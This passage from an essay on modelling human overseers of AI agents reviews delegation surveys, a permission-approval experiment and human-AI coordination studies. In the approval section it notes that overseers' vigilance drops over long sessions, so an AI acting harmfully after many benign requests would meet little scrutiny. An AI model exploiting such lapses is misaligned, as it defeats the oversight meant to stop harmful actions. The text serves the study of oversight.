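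Part of this gap comes from the work that experts do and the models they use. After controlling for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step on a five-level scale of expertise adds 9% more actions, or about 41% from novice to expert, compared with 140% in the raw figures. A language model rated expertise from the same transcripts, partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so the rating depends partly on how the user supervised the agent. The study shows that people delegate differently from one another, but not that anyone delegated differently when the system changed.

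*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. The respondents were asked how independently the agents worked in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the answers, and differences between activities for only 2.1%. A modeller who knows the task but not the overseer would therefore predict the overseer's supervision poorly.

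The survey also gives some reason to doubt that people respond optimally to risk. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long each person had used agents, which matters because people who use agents more may both hear about more problems and approve more actions. Developers who gave agents more independence also didn't compensate with closer checks or additional safeguards.

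In another part of the survey, what people wanted did match the faults they had dealt with. Among developers who had stepped in because an agent used too much time or money, 63% wanted it to check in when it used more than expected, compared with 20% of the others. They may have learned from those failures, which would count as a response to the system. But the survey recorded what people said they did and wanted at one point in time, so it can't show whether their checking changed after a failure.

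### A dangerous command among harmless ones

An experiment can avoid some of these problems because the researchers know what each person saw. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it had no harmful effect.

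The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time overall, but their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check that Anthropic calls auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length. Anthropic used these results to argue for making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the comparison.

A model that gives the human a single refusal rate cannot represent the drop from 17% to 5%. A chance node that used the 13.6% average would overstate the chance of a refusal late in a session almost threefold. The modeller could correct this by adding an arrow to the node from the number of earlier requests, without modelling the human as a strategic decision-maker.

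The drop has several possible explanations. The testers may have got tired, or careless testers may have clicked through more requests and so made up more of the late group. The testers may also have learned from the system's behaviour. Suppose a tester starts out expecting one dangerous command in ten, as confidently as if she had already seen ten commands. After 50 harmless ones, she would expect one in 60. If checking loses her 1 point and missing a danger loses her 10, as in the inspection game, she should then stop checking. An AI system that behaved well for 50 requests and then attempted something harmful would do so when she was least careful, even though her inference was reasonable.

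An experimenter could separate tiredness from learning by giving two groups equally long sessions with different numbers of dangerous commands. Anthropic's experiment varied session length but planted only one dangerous command per person. It therefore shows that refusals change over a session, but not that people respond to the system's reliability.

It doesn't show whether the testers' choices were optimal either. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each request takes ten seconds to read. Reading all 1,000 takes about 2.8 hours. That is worthwhile if it prevents the loss of a company's database, but perhaps not for a tester working on someone else's practice project.

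Real users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. They evidently treat the two differently, but they could still be following a fixed policy that depends on the type of question.

Auto mode changes which requests people see, so the 97% approval rate may no longer apply. Suppose a developer used to receive 1,000 requests and reject 30. Auto mode now handles 950 that she would have approved and leaves her 50, including all 30 that she would reject. If she judges each request as before, her approval rate falls to 40%. If she was clicking through out of habit, it stays at 97%. The modeller can't tell from her old approval rate which of these to expect.

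### Cooks who don't play like the AI's copy

Another kind of experiment compares models of human behaviour by training an AI with each one and then pairing it with real people. An early example, *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks fill pots with onions and deliver soup.

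Carroll and colleagues trained one AI with copies of itself and another with a population of similar AIs. Each learned to rely on a partner who played much as it did, roughly as a player in equilibrium would. They trained a third AI with a fixed model that imitated people. To build this model, they recorded about 16 games between two humans in each kitchen and used about half of them. They then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played in five kitchens with one of the three AIs.

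The AI trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the other two AIs in the rest. Its overall lead over each was statistically significant (p = .01 against the AI trained with copies of itself, and p < .01 against the other). In one kitchen, an AI trained with copies of itself used only the top pot and stood waiting for its soup while its human partner filled the bottom one.

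Expecting a partner to play optimally is particularly harmful when the AI and its partner share a payoff. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small games. In the competitive game, the AI expects 3 from a perfect opponent and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it expects 8 from a perfect partner and gets 1 when the partner makes a mistake. An AI that relies on its human overseer to catch its errors is in the same position as the AI in the cooperative game.

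The experiment is good evidence that people don't start out playing their part in the AI's equilibrium, but it doesn't show that their policy is fixed. Carroll and colleagues saw people learn to anticipate their partner during the game. Some AIs kept trying to deliver soup by one route even when the human was blocking it, and people learned to stay out of the way. The AI trained with the human model could not take advantage of such learning, because that model did not learn during the game.

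This learning may also explain why the human model helped less with real people than in simulation, where the test partner was another fixed imitation of a human. Real people could work out how to get good results from an AI with rigid habits. The human model also predicted real people less accurately than it predicted the simulated partner, which may also have reduced the benefit. Carroll and colleagues observed people anticipating the AI's behaviour but did not measure it.

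The human model imitated people who were playing with other people, and it was still useful when people played with an AI. A fixed policy estimated under one partner can therefore be a better guide for a modeller than assuming the human is optimal, even if it leaves out how people adapt to a new partner.

Later researchers questioned whether the AI needs an accurate model of people at all. Carroll and colleagues had thought it unlikely that their human model helped only by exposing the AI to more varied situations. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an AI trained on varied conventions, or ways of dividing up the work, outscored an expert human partner in one Overcooked kitchen (p = 0.045). Varied training can thus replace some knowledge of the particular human.

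The training partners have to vary in the right way, however. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an AI whose training partners had different conventions but all aimed for the highest score. When it met a human who preferred to cook with tomatoes, it added onions to her soup and made it worthless. The paper recommends including training partners with preferences that lower the score. People can be consistent and predictable without being optimal by the modeller's measure.

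### Predicting the next block

*AssistanceZero* tested eight human models in a version of the building game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a house from a plan that only the person can see. Two models aimed to finish the house efficiently, three imitated recorded people, and three combined imitation with planning. The data came from 18 games played by five people, nine played alone and nine with an experienced human player as the assistant.

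The table compares six of the models. A model's prediction error is lower when it gave a higher probability to what the person did next.

| Human model | Error, person alone | Error, person with assistant | House built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient builder, no planning ahead | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% |
| Efficient builder, planning ahead | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% |
| Imitates people alone | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% |
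| Imitates people with an assistant | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% |
| Imitates both | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% |
| Imitates both and plans ahead | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% |
| Real people | – | – | 80% |

The two efficient builders predicted people's actions very badly. The game has more than 20,000 possible actions. If the errors use natural logarithms, as is usual, giving 20,000 actions equal probability would produce an error of about 9.9. The first model did worse than that because it gave high probability to actions that people didn't take. This is evidence that people don't act optimally on the task, but it doesn't directly test whether they give a best response to an assistant, because both efficient builders had learned to build alone.

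The best model of a person depends on what the modeller wants to predict. Pure imitation predicted the next action most accurately, but its small errors accumulated, and it built only about half as much in ten minutes as people did. Adding planning made it slightly worse at predicting single actions but brought its overall speed much closer to people's. Similarly, the best model for predicting a human overseer's next approval may not be the best for predicting how many harmful actions she will stop in a month.

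The third and fourth rows are slight evidence that people act differently when they have help. Each of these models was better at predicting people in the situation it had learned from. But the differences are only 0.02 and 0.09, and the data come from five people.

People's actions also depended on what had happened earlier in the game. For people building alone, the model that imitated both kinds of game had an error of 1.89 with memory and 2.13 without it. Memory may help because people change as they play, or because it helps the model estimate a particular player's skill. In the second case, each person's policy could be fixed even though the model's predictions change during the game.

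In the final test, 16 people each built the same house five times, once for practice and then under four conditions in random order. On a five-point scale, their average helpfulness rating was 3.1 for an assistant trained with the last model in the table, 1.7 for an assistant that imitated a human helper, and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed fewer building actions with the first assistant than alone. This shows that a fixed human model can be good enough to train a useful assistant. The two AI assistants differed in how they learned as well as in their model of the human, so the ratings don't show how much the human model contributed.

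Assistants trained with the efficient builders did worst of all, but *AssistanceZero* tested them only with simulated humans. None of the 16 participants played with one, so they could not learn its habits and compensate for its mistaken expectations, as some of the Overcooked players had.
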